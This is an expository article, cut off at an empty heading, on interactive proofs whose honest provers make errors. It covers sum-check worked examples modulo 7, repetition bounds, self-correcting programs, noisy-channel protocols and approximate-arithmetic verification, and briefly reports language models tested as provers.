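# Interactive Proofs with Provers That Make Honest Errors

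## What interactive proofs guarantee and where honest errors enter

An interactive proof lets a weak computer, called the verifier, check a claim made by a stronger, untrusted computer, called the prover. The prover states the claim, and the verifier asks randomly chosen questions about it, checks the answers, and accepts or rejects the claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai presented a closely related one at the same conference. A few years later, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier running in polynomial time can check any claim that a computer with polynomial memory could settle, even if settling it would take exponentially long. Here, "polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

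The classical theory assumes that a prover with a true claim answers every question perfectly. Computers that work with rounded numbers, trained models, and human experts do not meet that standard. Such a prover may try to follow the rules and still occasionally send a wrong or inexact message, which is an honest error. The difficulty is to tolerate these errors without making the verifier easier to fool.

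### Completeness and soundness

Suppose the prover claims that two graphs (networks of points and lines) differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it started from. If the graphs differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same up to labels, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 independent questions of this sort, so a prover making a false claim has a 1 in 2^24 chance, or about 1 in 17 million, of answering them all correctly.

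Two numbers describe how well a protocol works. Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from the honest prover. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim. The graph protocol has completeness 1 and a soundness error of one in 2^24. Textbook definitions are much looser, typically requiring completeness of at least 2/3 and a soundness error of at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict moves completeness towards 1 and the soundness error towards 0. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) sketch the calculation.

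Under the definition in lecture notes from Georgetown University, soundness must hold against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power that uses all of it to try to trick the verifier. Completeness requires only that some prover strategy convinces the verifier of true claims.

Early work put no limit on the honest prover's computation, which is little use to someone who wants to rent computing power and check the results. In a doubly efficient protocol, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than the computation itself requires. Soundness can still hold against provers with unlimited computing power.

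Some computations also depend on things that nobody can write down as a program. Checking a long legal contract, for instance, may require a lawyer's opinion on each passage. Theorists model such a source as an oracle, which answers questions without showing how it got the answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use oracles to represent human judgment and outside databases such as the web, and look for verifiers that consult the oracle far less often than the full computation would.

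Probabilistically checkable proofs and debate are both closely related to interactive proofs. A probabilistically checkable proof is written in a redundant format that lets a verifier catch a false claim with good probability by reading only a few randomly chosen places. In a debate, two provers defend opposite answers before a verifier, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

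### The sum-check protocol with actual numbers

Many interactive proofs, including Shamir's, use the sum-check protocol of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The prover claims that the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1 is H. With 30 variables, that sum has over a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 short checks and one evaluation of the polynomial.

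The MIT lecture notes use the polynomial f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, with arithmetic modulo 7. Only the remainder after division by 7 counts, so 11 equals 4. When each variable is either 0 or 1, the four terms are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the true total is 4.

An honest prover claims H = 4. In the first round, it sums f over x2 = 0 and x2 = 1, leaving x1 free, and sends the resulting polynomial g1(x) = 1 + 2x. The verifier checks that g1(0) + g1(1) = 1 + 3 = 4, as claimed. It then draws a random number from 0 to 6, say 5, and computes g1(5) = 11, which is 4 modulo 7. The prover must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 4 modulo 7. It sends g2(x) = 5 + x, and the verifier checks that g2(0) + g2(1) = 5 + 6 = 11, which is again 4. The verifier draws a second random number, say 3, and computes g2(3) = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. It then evaluates f for the first time and accepts because f(5, 3) is also 1 modulo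 7.

Now suppose a cheating prover claims that H = 5. The true first polynomial would fail the first check because its values add up to 4, so the prover sends 1 + 3x, whose values 1 and 4 add up to 5. At the random point 5, this polynomial gives 16, which is 2 modulo 7, while the true one gives 4. The prover must now defend the false claim that the remaining sum is 2. It sends 5 + 6x, whose values 5 and 4 add up to 9, or 2, so the second check also passes. At the second random point, 3, this polynomial gives 23, or 2. The verifier computes f(5, 3) = 1 and rejects because the two values differ.

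The cheating prover would have succeeded if the verifier's first random number had been 0. The polynomials 1 + 3x and 1 + 2x agree only at x = 0, so the remaining claim would have been true and the prover could have defended it honestly. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. If f has v variables, with degree at most d in each, and the verifier draws its numbers from a set S of size |S|, then each round gives the cheating prover a chance of at most d/|S| of a lucky draw. Over all v rounds, the soundness error is at most vd/|S|. For the toy example, the bound is 2/7, about 0.286, and the best cheating strategy succeeds with probability 13/49, about 0.265.

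Real applications use far larger sets. Shu and colleagues work modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, with up to 400 rounds and degree at most five, which gives a soundness error below 2^−50.

### How an honest slip turns into a rejection

Suppose the honest prover is defending the true claim, H = 4, but gets the slope wrong and sends 1 + 3x instead of 1 + 2x. The values add up to 5, so the verifier rejects. The cheating prover sent the same message to support H = 5, so the verifier can't tell from the message whether it came from a mistake or a lie. Even when mistakes cancel in the sum, the verifier will usually still reject. If the prover sends the values 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 3, the first check passes, but the next honest message will match only if the random number was 4, which happens one time in seven.

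The verifier has rejected a true claim, which is a safer failure than accepting a false one. Soundness covers all provers, including well-meaning ones who make mistakes. A deliberate cheat could send anything a sloppy prover sends, and the soundness error already allows for that cheat. So honest mistakes cannot raise the soundness error of a protocol whose checks stay the same. In *Interactive Coding for Interactive Proofs*, Bishop and Dodis apply the same argument to noisy communication lines by treating the noise and the cheating prover together as another cheating prover.

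A prover's honest errors weaken completeness. The lecture notes from Georgetown University mention a theorem that any interactive proof with imperfect completeness can be converted into one with perfect completeness. The theorem does not help here, because it deals with failures caused by the verifier's random choices, and the new protocol still needs a prover that makes no errors.

Shu and colleagues tested ten language models as provers, giving them only true claims to prove, along with tools and a ten-minute limit. On the 40 cases that needed several rounds of interaction, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got the verifier to accept 24. The protocols had perfect completeness or a completeness error below one in ten billion, so chance explains practically none of the rejections. In many of the failures, the model never found a workable method. But mistakes in handling the interaction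 or the tools occurred in 17.5% of Sol's runs and 45% of those of a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's score from 9 cases to 14.

Loosening the checks does not reliably save an honest prover that makes a small error. Suppose the verifier in the toy example lets every comparison miss by one in either direction. The honest prover who sent 1 + 3x in support of H = 4 then passes the first check. Its later messages are correct, but at the random number r that the verifier draws, its first polynomial is off by r. The prover therefore passes the remaining checks only if r is 0, 1 or 6, so the verifier accepts this true claim with probability 3/7.

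The cheat does much better. With H = 5 it sends 1 + 3x as before, and after the random number 5 it has to defend a remaining sum of 2. It then sends 4 + x, which is one less than the true polynomial. The values 4 and 5 add up to 9, which is 2 modulo 7, as required, and at every possible random point the polynomial is exactly one below the true value, which the loosened check allows. This trick always works because shifting the second polynomial by one changes its sum by two and the loosened comparison allows one more, so the cheat can make up a difference of three in either direction, which covers all seven numbers. The verifier now accepts every false claim from a competent cheat and rejects most true claims from a slightly careless prover.

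A bigger field (the set of numbers the arithmetic uses) would stop this particular cheat, but it would not help the honest prover, which would almost never pass. The slip in the slope grows with the random number, which could then be anything up to the size of the field. Modular arithmetic has no useful notion of being nearly right. Partly for this reason, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, move sum-check to the real and complex numbers, where they can require each equality to hold only to within a tolerance δ and still bound what a cheating prover gains. The prover still gains something because, as Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, a polynomial can be small at a random point without being zero there, so a cheating prover can shrink its error a little in every round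 without needing an exact coincidence.

The errors discussed so far are the prover's. A verifier can also err, and a botched check can let a false claim through. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who checks a language model's argument step by step, when either can make mistakes. Its soundness guarantee requires a bound on the person's error rate. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is a product over rounds, so it shrinks with every check. If the model answers adequately 95% of the time and the person checks correctly 95% of the time, that chance falls to about 0.36 after ten rounds.

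### Five kinds of honest error

A remedy that works against one kind of honest error can be useless against another, so it pays to keep them apart.

In the mildest case, errors are random, and the prover gets each answer wrong independently with probability η. In the graph protocol, a prover with η = 0.05 answers all 24 questions correctly with probability 0.95^24, about 0.29, so a verifier that requires a perfect score will reject a true claim about seven times in ten. If asked the same question again, the prover will probably answer correctly, so the verifier can reduce the effect of these errors by repeating questions.

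With bounded numerical error, by contrast, every message is slightly off and none is far off, so repetition cannot produce an exact one. Even identical machines may disagree. Bitan and colleagues point out that the sum of rounded numbers depends on the order of the additions, which programmers usually cannot control on a graphics processor. Most existing systems avoid the problem by fixing a rounding rule in advance, translating the rounded computation into exact modular arithmetic, and proving that the prover followed the rule exactly. Bitan and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that it proves the exact execution of a computation that only approximates the one people care about.

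Some provers give wrong answers on a fixed but unknown set of questions. A trained model may be right on 99% of inputs and reliably wrong on the rest, and nobody can say in advance which inputs those are. For a user whose question falls in the bad set, completeness is zero, and asking again returns the same wrong answer. Results about trained provers therefore often pair soundness for every false claim with completeness only on average over some distribution of inputs. Chen and colleagues describe the "self-proving models" of Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum in these terms.

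Asking several sources is the standard precaution against error, but it fails when the errors have a common cause. If eleven judges are each wrong on 10% of questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. If they all hold the same misconceptions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the near-unanimous votes make the result look more reliable than it is. Human judges seem uncomfortably close to the second case. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes their biases as highly correlated across time and across different judges. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority, to make a computation tolerant of mistaken judgments, but this works only as far as the mistakes are independent.

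By the argument above, soundness holds even when the prover's errors share a cause. But if the judges who serve as the oracle make errors that share a cause, a cheating prover can steer the conversation towards questions they get wrong. AISI lists whether a debate protocol can prevent this as an open problem.

Transmission errors corrupt messages between the parties. Protecting each message separately with an error-correcting code tolerates very little noise. As the survey *Coding for Interactive Communication* explains, this fails once there is enough noise to corrupt a single message, which in a protocol with r rounds is only about 1/r of the traffic. Better schemes let the parties replay a damaged round, but they need care to preserve soundness, because a cheating prover can claim that the channel corrupted its message, ask for a replay, and change its answer after seeing what the verifier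 was going to ask next.

Bishop and Dodis close that loophole by having the verifier draw fresh random numbers whenever the conversation backs up. A cheating prover still gains something from the extra attempts. With r rounds and at most U backward steps per party, there are at most 2^(r+4U) patterns of backing up, and the soundness error can grow by at most that factor. The designer therefore starts with a protocol whose soundness error is small enough to offset this growth. For 10 rounds and 5 backward steps, the factor is 2^30, so running 31 parallel copies of a protocol with soundness error 1/2 keeps the final error to at most 1/2, which further repetition can lower. With this method, every claim that has an interactive proof over an error-free line also has one over a line on which an adversary corrupts a small constant fraction of everything sent.

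### Accepting, rejecting and the gap between

When a protocol tolerates errors, a false claim can still be acceptable. If the exact result of a computation is 4, for example, a claimed output of 4.0001 is close enough for most uses. Das and colleagues therefore state the goal with two thresholds, Δ0 and a larger Δ. Let C(x) be the exact output of a computation C on input x, and let y be the output the prover claims. The verifier must accept the honest prover whenever the error |y − C(x)| is at most Δ0, and must reject every prover with high probability whenever the error is greater than Δ. Between the two thresholds, it may accept or reject.

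With Δ0 = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1, the verifier always accepts an honest prover's claim of 4.0005, rejects a claim of 4.2 with high probability no matter which prover makes it, and may accept or reject a claim of 4.05. Computer scientists call this a promise problem because the guarantees apply only to inputs that are promised to lie outside the gap.

A verifier that rounds cannot reliably enforce a single threshold. With a cutoff at exactly 0.1, it would have to distinguish an error of 0.0999999 from one of 0.1000001, when its own arithmetic may be off by more than the difference. The gap between the acceptance and rejection thresholds leaves room for rounding on both sides and for the extra freedom that looser checks give a cheating prover. If the gap has to be wider, either an honest prover must be more accurate to be guaranteed acceptance, or users must tolerate larger errors.

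A similar formulation works for errors that have no size, such as wrong yes-or-no answers, by counting the errors instead of measuring a distance. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of its oracle answers change. The verifier can therefore overlook wrong answers up to that fraction, and needs to catch only a prover that falsifies more.

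## Repetition and self-correction for provers that sometimes answer wrongly

An honest prover that makes random errors will fail some runs of a protocol and pass others, so the verifier can run the protocol many times and accept if enough runs pass. If the prover always gets certain questions wrong, repeating the protocol won't help, and the verifier has to work out the answers from other questions that the prover is likely to get right.

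### Accepting when enough runs pass

Suppose a protocol has 20 messages and the prover gets each one wrong with probability η = 0.02. A run passes only if all 20 are right, which has probability 0.98^20, or about 67%. This is the completeness c of a single run. Let s be its soundness error, say 1%. Over n runs, the honest prover passes cn times on average, and a cheating prover passes at most sn times on average. The verifier accepts if at least n(c + s)/2 runs pass, which is halfway between cn and sn.

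The verdict is then wrong only if the share of passing runs strays from its average by at least (c − s)/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, limits the probability of this to exp(−n(c − s)^2/2). To push it down to ε, the verifier needs

n ≥ 2 ln(1/ε)/(c − s)^2

runs. With a gap of 0.66 and ε = 0.001, that comes to 32 runs, of which 11 must pass. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious. Exact binomial probabilities show that 12 runs are enough, with acceptance at three passes.

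Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs, and the gap shrinks quickly as protocols get longer. With 100 messages, the honest prover passes a run 13% of the time, and the formula gives 919 runs. With 200 messages, it passes 1.8% of the time, and the formula gives about 240,000 runs (a sharper calculation gives about 9,000). From 228 messages on, the honest prover passes less often than the best cheat, so no threshold can separate them.

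It therefore helps to lower the soundness error of a single run before repeating it. This takes little extra work in sum-check, because the verifier can draw its random numbers from a larger set without adding a message. If a cheating prover passes a run only once in a billion tries, one pass is convincing enough for the verifier to stop and accept. The 200-message prover will then pass at least once within 390 runs with probability 99.9%.

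That still takes 78,000 answers. Where each question has a single right answer, the verifier can get by with fewer by repeating questions instead of runs. It asks each question nine times and keeps the most common answer, which cuts the error rate from 2% to less than one in a million. Two runs of 200 questions, both of which must pass, then bring both failure probabilities below 1 in 1,000, even at the original soundness error of 1%. This takes only 3,600 answers. A cheating prover gains nothing from the repetition, because the verifier reduces its nine replies to one answer, which it could have given the first time.

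A cheating prover can also coordinate its behaviour across runs, so the runs may not be independent. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Mantri, 2026) proves a version of the bound that holds without independence. It requires only that the cheating prover's chance of passing the next run is at most s, whatever happened in earlier runs, and fresh random questions guarantee this. The honest prover must have a chance of at least c of passing each run, again whatever happened earlier. The protocol does not guarantee this, so it has to be assumed, and a trained model that misreads the same question the same way each time violates the assumption.

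Some protocols need a threshold even with a flawless prover, because the verifier's random choices can be unlucky. In one family of tests that Shu and colleagues give to language models, the verifier runs copies of the protocol in parallel and accepts if at least 64 succeed. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most e^−16, about 1 in 9 million, and the verifier almost never rejects a flawless proof of a true claim.

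### The perfect-completeness theorem

Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989) proved in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* that any interactive proof can be converted into one with perfect completeness.

Suppose the verifier tosses k coins in all. When the claim is true, the honest prover wins on most of the 2^k possible sequences of tosses and loses on a few. In the new protocol, the prover first sends k strings of k bits, which act as shifts, and the two parties then play k copies of the original game in parallel. The verifier uses the same k tosses for every copy, but in each copy it flips the tosses at the positions where that copy's shift has a 1. It accepts if at least one copy passes.

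For example, suppose there are three coin tosses and the prover loses only on the sequence 101. One copy uses the shift 000, which leaves the tosses unchanged, and another uses 001, which flips the last toss. The two copies can't both use the sequence 101, so the prover always wins at least one.

For the general case, let ε be the fraction of losing sequences. If the prover picks its k shifts at random, a given set of tosses makes every copy lose with probability ε^k. There are 2^k sets of tosses, so the probability that at least one of them does so is at most (2ε)^k. Furer and colleagues first repeat the original protocol until ε is at most 1/(3k). The bound is then far below 1, so some choice of shifts always works. A cheating prover now has k chances to win, which raises its probability of success to at most kε, or 1/3.

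A prover of limited power gains little from this because it can't check that its shifts work for all 2^k sets of tosses. It could pick them at random, since almost any choice works, but then it is only almost certain to succeed, which ordinary repetition already achieves. For a prover that makes errors, the argument fails at an earlier step, because the proof assumes an optimal prover, so that the outcome depends only on the coins. When the outcome also depends on the prover's errors, there is no fixed set of losing tosses to avoid, and every copy may contain an error.

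Soundness error cannot be similarly eliminated. If the verifier could never accept a false claim, a single accepted conversation would be a proof that anyone could check, so the protocol would work only for claims that have short conventional proofs.

### Backing up one round at a time

Restarting a long run because of one bad message is wasteful. Bishop and Dodis's scheme for corrupted channels instead goes back one round and uses fresh random numbers. This can increase the soundness error by a factor of up to 2^(r+4U) for r rounds and U backward steps per party.

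The two parties must first detect that an error has occurred. Each keeps its own transcript, and with every message it sends a short fingerprint of that transcript, computed with a fresh random key. An error-correcting code protects the message and fingerprint together. If the fingerprints disagree, the party whose transcript has more rounds erases its last round. If the transcripts are the same length, both parties erase their last round.

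Bishop and Dodis measure progress as the number of rounds on which the transcripts agree, minus the number of rounds either party has recorded beyond that point. An exchange that arrives intact raises this measure by at least one, except in the rare case where different transcripts have the same fingerprint. A corrupted exchange lowers it by at most three, but to corrupt an exchange the adversary must change more symbols than the error-correcting code can fix. If any two codewords differ in at least a fraction β of their symbols, and the adversary can corrupt at most a fraction β/36 of all traffic, then 2r exchanges are enough to complete r rounds. For β = 0.1, the protocol tolerates corruption of about 0.28% of all traffic.

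The soundness proof converts a cheating prover that follows a pattern of backward steps fixed in advance into a cheating prover against the original protocol. The new prover simulates the erased rounds itself and plays the surviving ones with the real verifier. The first prover's success probability for that pattern is therefore at most the original soundness error, and summing over all patterns gives the factor.

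Comparing fingerprints can reveal a corrupted answer, though not a wrong answer that the prover believes, because the mistake goes into both transcripts. The fingerprints then match and neither party backs up. But the rules let either party ask to go back at any time, so a prover that notices its own mistakes can back up to correct them. Suppose the 20-round prover with a 2% error rate catches every mistake right after sending it. Four backward steps are then enough about 9,999 times in 10,000. They multiply the soundness error by at most 2^36, so a protocol that starts with a soundness error of 2^−46 ends with one below 1 in 1,000.

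An adversary who controls the channel can undermine the usual majority vote over repeated runs by concentrating its corruption on a few of them. Bishop and Dodis therefore design for only a tenth of the corruption that each run could withstand. At most a tenth of the runs can then exceed their limit, so to win the vote the adversary must also defeat at least two-fifths of all runs by luck, with at most a one-third chance in each.

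Parallel repetition makes the starting soundness error small enough for proofs but, as far as anyone knows, not for arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Bishop and Dodis cite strong evidence that it fails for arguments in general, and they leave error-resilient arguments as an open problem.

### Noise in the data that the verifier consults

Mantri deals with noise in a third place, the stored data against which the verifier checks the prover. A quantum computer can solve the problem, and an ordinary computer has to verify the answer. The input is a tree in which each node hides a secret string of bits. The node's code table stores the secret redundantly, and its data table holds the node's value at the position given by the secret. Every table entry is itself the value of a node lower down, so the verifier can look up only the leaves directly. The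 prover sends a node's secret, and the verifier picks a random position in the code table. They then repeat the procedure one level down to check that the entry at that position matches the encoding of the secret.

In this code, the encodings of any two secrets differ in exactly half of their positions. If 5% of a table's entries are wrong, the true secret still matches at least 95% of the table, and any other secret matches at most 55%. These two bounds get closer as the noise rises, and both equal 75% at a noise rate of 1/4. For any fixed rate below 1/4, the verifier can run many trials and accept if at least three-quarters succeed, which gives completeness of at least 0.99 and a soundness error of at most 0.01. The analysis also allows for a small error rate in the honest prover, whose quantum computation sometimes returns the wrong secret.

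The constants in Mantri's proof require 148 trials per claim at 5% noise and 2,600 at 20%. Each trial produces two claims on the level below, so the work multiplies with each level. Over three levels, the verifier makes at most 64 lookups with clean tables and about 26 million at 5% noise. The guarantee applies to the code table at each node, so it doesn't cover arbitrary damage to the leaves.

These errors are permanent, so rereading a wrong entry gives the same wrong bit. The verifier succeeds because it reads different entries, all of which the code relates to the same secret. The same idea can help when a prover's own answers are wrong in fixed places.

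### Programs that check and correct themselves

Work on fixed errors began with software. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers, which test whether a program's answer on a particular input is right by calling the same program on other inputs. In *Approximate Testing with Relative Error*, Kiwi, Magniez and Santha describe the related ideas that followed. A self-tester checks that a program is right on most inputs, and a self-corrector uses such a program to get the right answer on every input with high probability. All three may treat the program as a black box, but they must do something simpler than computing the function themselves.

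A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, gives the example of a program that decides whether two graphs are the same up to labels. If the program supplies a relabelling, the checker tests it. If the program answers that the graphs differ, the checker plays the graph protocol's shuffling game with the program as prover, asking in each round whether the shuffled graph matches the first one. Each round exposes a wrong answer with probability at least one half.

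The checker is a verifier and the program is its prover, where the honest prover can only compute the function in question. The checker may report a fault if any of its calls to the program returns a wrong answer, even when the program answered the user's query correctly. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs will make at least one error in 20 random calls about 64% of the time.

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to correct such a program when the function is linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. To find f(x), the verifier draws a random r, asks the program P for its values at x + r and at r, and subtracts:

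f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

P may always fail at x, but r and x + r are each random points. If P is wrong on 5% of inputs, each call fails with probability 5%, and the difference P(x + r) − P(r) is wrong with probability at most 10%. This bound holds even though the two calls depend on each other, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the two chances.

For example, let f(x) = 7x modulo 101, and let P return 0 on the five inputs 10, 23, 44, 58 and 91 and the right answer elsewhere. P always returns 0 for f(10), though the right answer is 70. Suppose the verifier instead draws a random r and computes P(10 + r) − P(r) modulo 101. If r is 37, P correctly returns 26 for f(47) and 57 for f(37), and the difference is −31, which is 70 modulo 101. Ten of the 101 possible draws give a wrong answer. If r is 23, for instance, the result is 29.

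The verifier repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. With 11 repetitions, or 22 calls, the majority is wrong at most about three times in 10,000, and with 21 repetitions about once in 700,000. The user with the bad input, who previously had no chance of a right answer, now almost always gets one. The number of calls grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the failure probability the user will accept. Warmbrand (2003) works through the tester and the corrector with this parameter in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. Since each repetition must be right more than half the time, P may be wrong on up to a quarter of its inputs.

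P has to be tested for this accuracy. The linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld draws random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y). MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* proves that if the check fails for a fraction δ < 1/16 of all pairs, then P agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction 2δ of inputs.

The proof uses the self-corrector. Let g(x) be the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over all y. When few comparisons fail, g is linear, and for every x, P(x + y) − P(y) equals g(x) for an overwhelming majority of the y's. If P and g disagree at some x, then P(x + y) − P(y) equals P(x) for at most half of the y's, so the comparison fails for at least half of the pairs that contain this x. If such x's made up more than a fraction 2δ of the inputs, more than a fraction δ of all pairs would fail.

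A program that is wrong on a scattered 1% of inputs fails about 3% of comparisons, which certifies it as within 6% of linear, close enough for correction. A program that is wrong on 5% fails about 14%, which is too many for this proof, although MIT gives the true limit as 2/9. A function found by Don Coppersmith shows that the limit can't be higher. In arithmetic modulo 81, for example, let f(x) be 0, 1 or −1 when x leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, respectively, on division by 3. The comparison fails only when x and y both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 2, which happens 2/9 of the time. Yet the nearest linear function, which is 0 everywhere, disagrees with f on two-thirds of inputs.

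Passing the test shows only that P is close to some linear function. A program that computes 8x instead of 7x passes every time. But a linear function modulo 101 is determined by its value at 1, so the verifier can compute the corrected value at 1 and check that it is 7.

### From linear functions to polynomials

Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991), in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, took the method beyond linear functions. If f is a polynomial of degree d over a large enough finite field, its values along any straight line form a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable, and d + 1 values determine it. The verifier draws a random direction r, asks for the values at x + r, x + 2r and so on up to x + (d + 1)r, and extends the pattern back to x. For degree 3 the rule is

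f(x) = 4f(x + r) − 6f(x + 2r) + 4f(x + 3r) − f(x + 4r).

Each of the four points is random, so a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs makes the result wrong at most 20% of the time, and a majority vote over repeated runs can correct these errors. For degree 9 the verifier needs ten points, which raises the bound on the error rate to 50%, so a majority vote is no longer guaranteed to give the correct answer.

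The verifier can do better by asking for more values than it needs. If it queries 30 points on the line, 1.5 answers are wrong on average, but it can recover a polynomial of degree 9 even if ten are wrong. The chance of 11 or more wrong answers is at most 1.5/11, about 14%, which is low enough for voting to work again. The prover sends low-degree polynomials in sum-check, and the same line-based tests let verifiers read damaged proof strings.

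### Programs that are slightly wrong everywhere

A program that computes with rounded numbers may never return an exactly right answer, and its votes may all differ. As Kiwi and colleagues describe, testers for approximate programs therefore take the median of the votes instead of the most common value. Suppose P is within 0.01 of a linear function on 95% of inputs and far off on the rest. If P(x + r) and P(r) are both within 0.01 of the function, the vote P(x + r) − P(r) is within 0.02 of the function's value at x. The median is also within 0.02 as long as more than half of the votes are.

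The possible error in the result grows steeply with the polynomial's degree. In the rule for cubic polynomials, the weights 4, 6, 4 and 1 add up to 15, so errors of 0.01 in the four answers can produce an error of 0.15 in the result. For degree d the factor is 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 1,023 at degree 9. Over a finite field the large weights are harmless, because each answer is either right or wrong.

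Real numbers also lack a uniform distribution that stays the same when x is added. Sigal Ar, Blum, Codenotti and Peter Gemmell (1993) got around this in *Checking approximate computations over the reals* by using distributions that are similar but not identical. If r is uniform between −1,000 and 1,000 and x is 10, then x + r is uniform between −990 and 1,010. The two ranges overlap in 99.5% of their length, so the shift adds at most half a percentage point to the chance of hitting a bad input. The paper presents approximate checkers for matrix multiplication and inversion, systems of linear equations and determinants. These checkers also had to allow for badly conditioned problems, in which a tiny change in the input changes the output a lot, so an honest program can look badly wrong.

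If P passes the linearity test to within δ, meaning that P(x) + P(y) is always within δ of P(x + y), then P is close to an exactly linear function. Donald Hyers proved this in 1941, answering a question Stanisław Ulam had asked about functions in general. Setting y = x shows that P(2x)/2 is within δ/2 of P(x). Doubling again adds at most δ/4 to the difference, then δ/8, and so on. The values P(2^m x)/2^m therefore converge to a linear function of x that is within δ of P(x).

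Hyers's argument requires doubling inputs indefinitely, which no computer can do. Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Rubinfeld proved versions for limited ranges, and extended approximate testing and correction to polynomials and to functions with addition formulas, such as the tangent. The conclusion allows a larger error than the test does. In a theorem of Kiwi and colleagues, a program that passes nearly all comparisons to within a constant β is within 34β of a linear function on most inputs. The factor of 34 creates a gap between the acceptance and rejection thresholds, and any tolerant protocol has to leave such a gap.

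A constant tolerance works poorly for floating-point arithmetic because rounding errors grow with the numbers involved. A tolerance tight enough to catch bad programs on small inputs can fail good programs on large ones. Kiwi and colleagues therefore let the tolerance grow like |x|^p, for any p below 1. The guaranteed distance from a linear function is then a multiple of the tolerance. Their constant for this multiple contains the factor (1 + 2^p)/(2 − 2^p), which is 2 at p = 0, about 4 at p = 0.5 and about 21 at p = 0.9.

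At p = 1, where the error is proportional to the input, the theorem fails. The function x log2(|x| + 1) passes every comparison to within |x| + |y|, yet its distance from every straight line grows without bound. This is a problem because floating-point rounding produces this kind of error when the output grows in proportion to the input.

### Where self-correction stops

All of these methods need an equation that links the value at x to values at random points. Linear functions and polynomials have such an equation, but most functions do not. Even a polynomial may not have one if the program accepts too few inputs. Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan (2017), in *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids*, study polynomials in n variables whose inputs may only be 0 or 1. A line through such a point soon leaves the permitted inputs, so the usual method does not work. Testing is still possible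 with a number of queries that depends only on the degree, but correction over the real numbers needs a number that grows with n.

Human judgment is even less suited to self-correction, because no known equation expresses a lawyer's opinion of one clause in terms of opinions on randomly chosen clauses. The nearest substitute is to rephrase the question, but that does not produce a randomly chosen one.

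The prover's answers must also be fixed before the verifier draws its random numbers, because a prover that adapts to the questions can defeat the corrector. In the example modulo 101, the verifier finds f(10) by asking for the values at 47 and 37 and subtracting the second from the first. Suppose the prover correctly answers 26 for 47 but answers 52 for 37, which is 5 too low. The verifier then gets 75 instead of 70. If the prover lowers the second value by 5 every time, all the votes agree on 75, and taking more votes only makes the verifier more confident in the wrong answer. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989), by Blum and colleagues, is devoted to this problem.

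One defence is to make the prover write down all of its answers in advance, as in a probabilistically checkable proof. Another is to hide what the verifier wants to know. In *From Secrecy to Soundness*, Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz study a client that wants to correct a buggy server's honest mistakes without letting a malicious server fool it. The client encodes its real question several times, so that the server can work on it without learning the input, and mixes the encoded versions with dummy questions whose answers it already knows. If the server answers most of the dummies correctly, the client takes the majority answer to the real question.

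Suppose the client sends 100 real and 100 dummy questions and gives up if more than 20 dummies come back wrong. A server with a 5% error rate gets about five dummies wrong and almost never exceeds the limit. To fool the client, a malicious server must answer at least half of the real questions wrong but no more than 20 of the dummies. It can't tell the two kinds apart, so its chance of success is below 1 in 100,000.

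Applebaum and colleagues point out that hiding the question is not quite enough, because a server might treat every question alike and still cause errors only in the real ones. With some encodings, for example, the client ignores the server's reply when the input is all zeros, so dummies that use that input come out right whatever the server does. The fix is to have the server compute the answer scrambled with a random key that only the client knows, in a way that makes any wrong reply lead to a wrong result. Tampering then shows up in the dummies as often as in the real questions. This method works for many more functions than the linearity trick does, but someone still has to write the function as an explicit computation before the client can encode it.

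## Sum-check with approximate equality

Testers for approximate programs accept small discrepancies, but they assume that the program doesn't adapt its answers to the questions. In an interactive proof, a cheating prover picks each message after seeing the verifier's earlier random numbers, so it can exploit any discrepancy the verifier allows. Bitan and colleagues proved in a paper for the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT 2026 that sum-check can withstand such a prover. Their protocol keeps the messages of the exact version but accepts approximate equality in every comparison.

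### Where the tolerance enters

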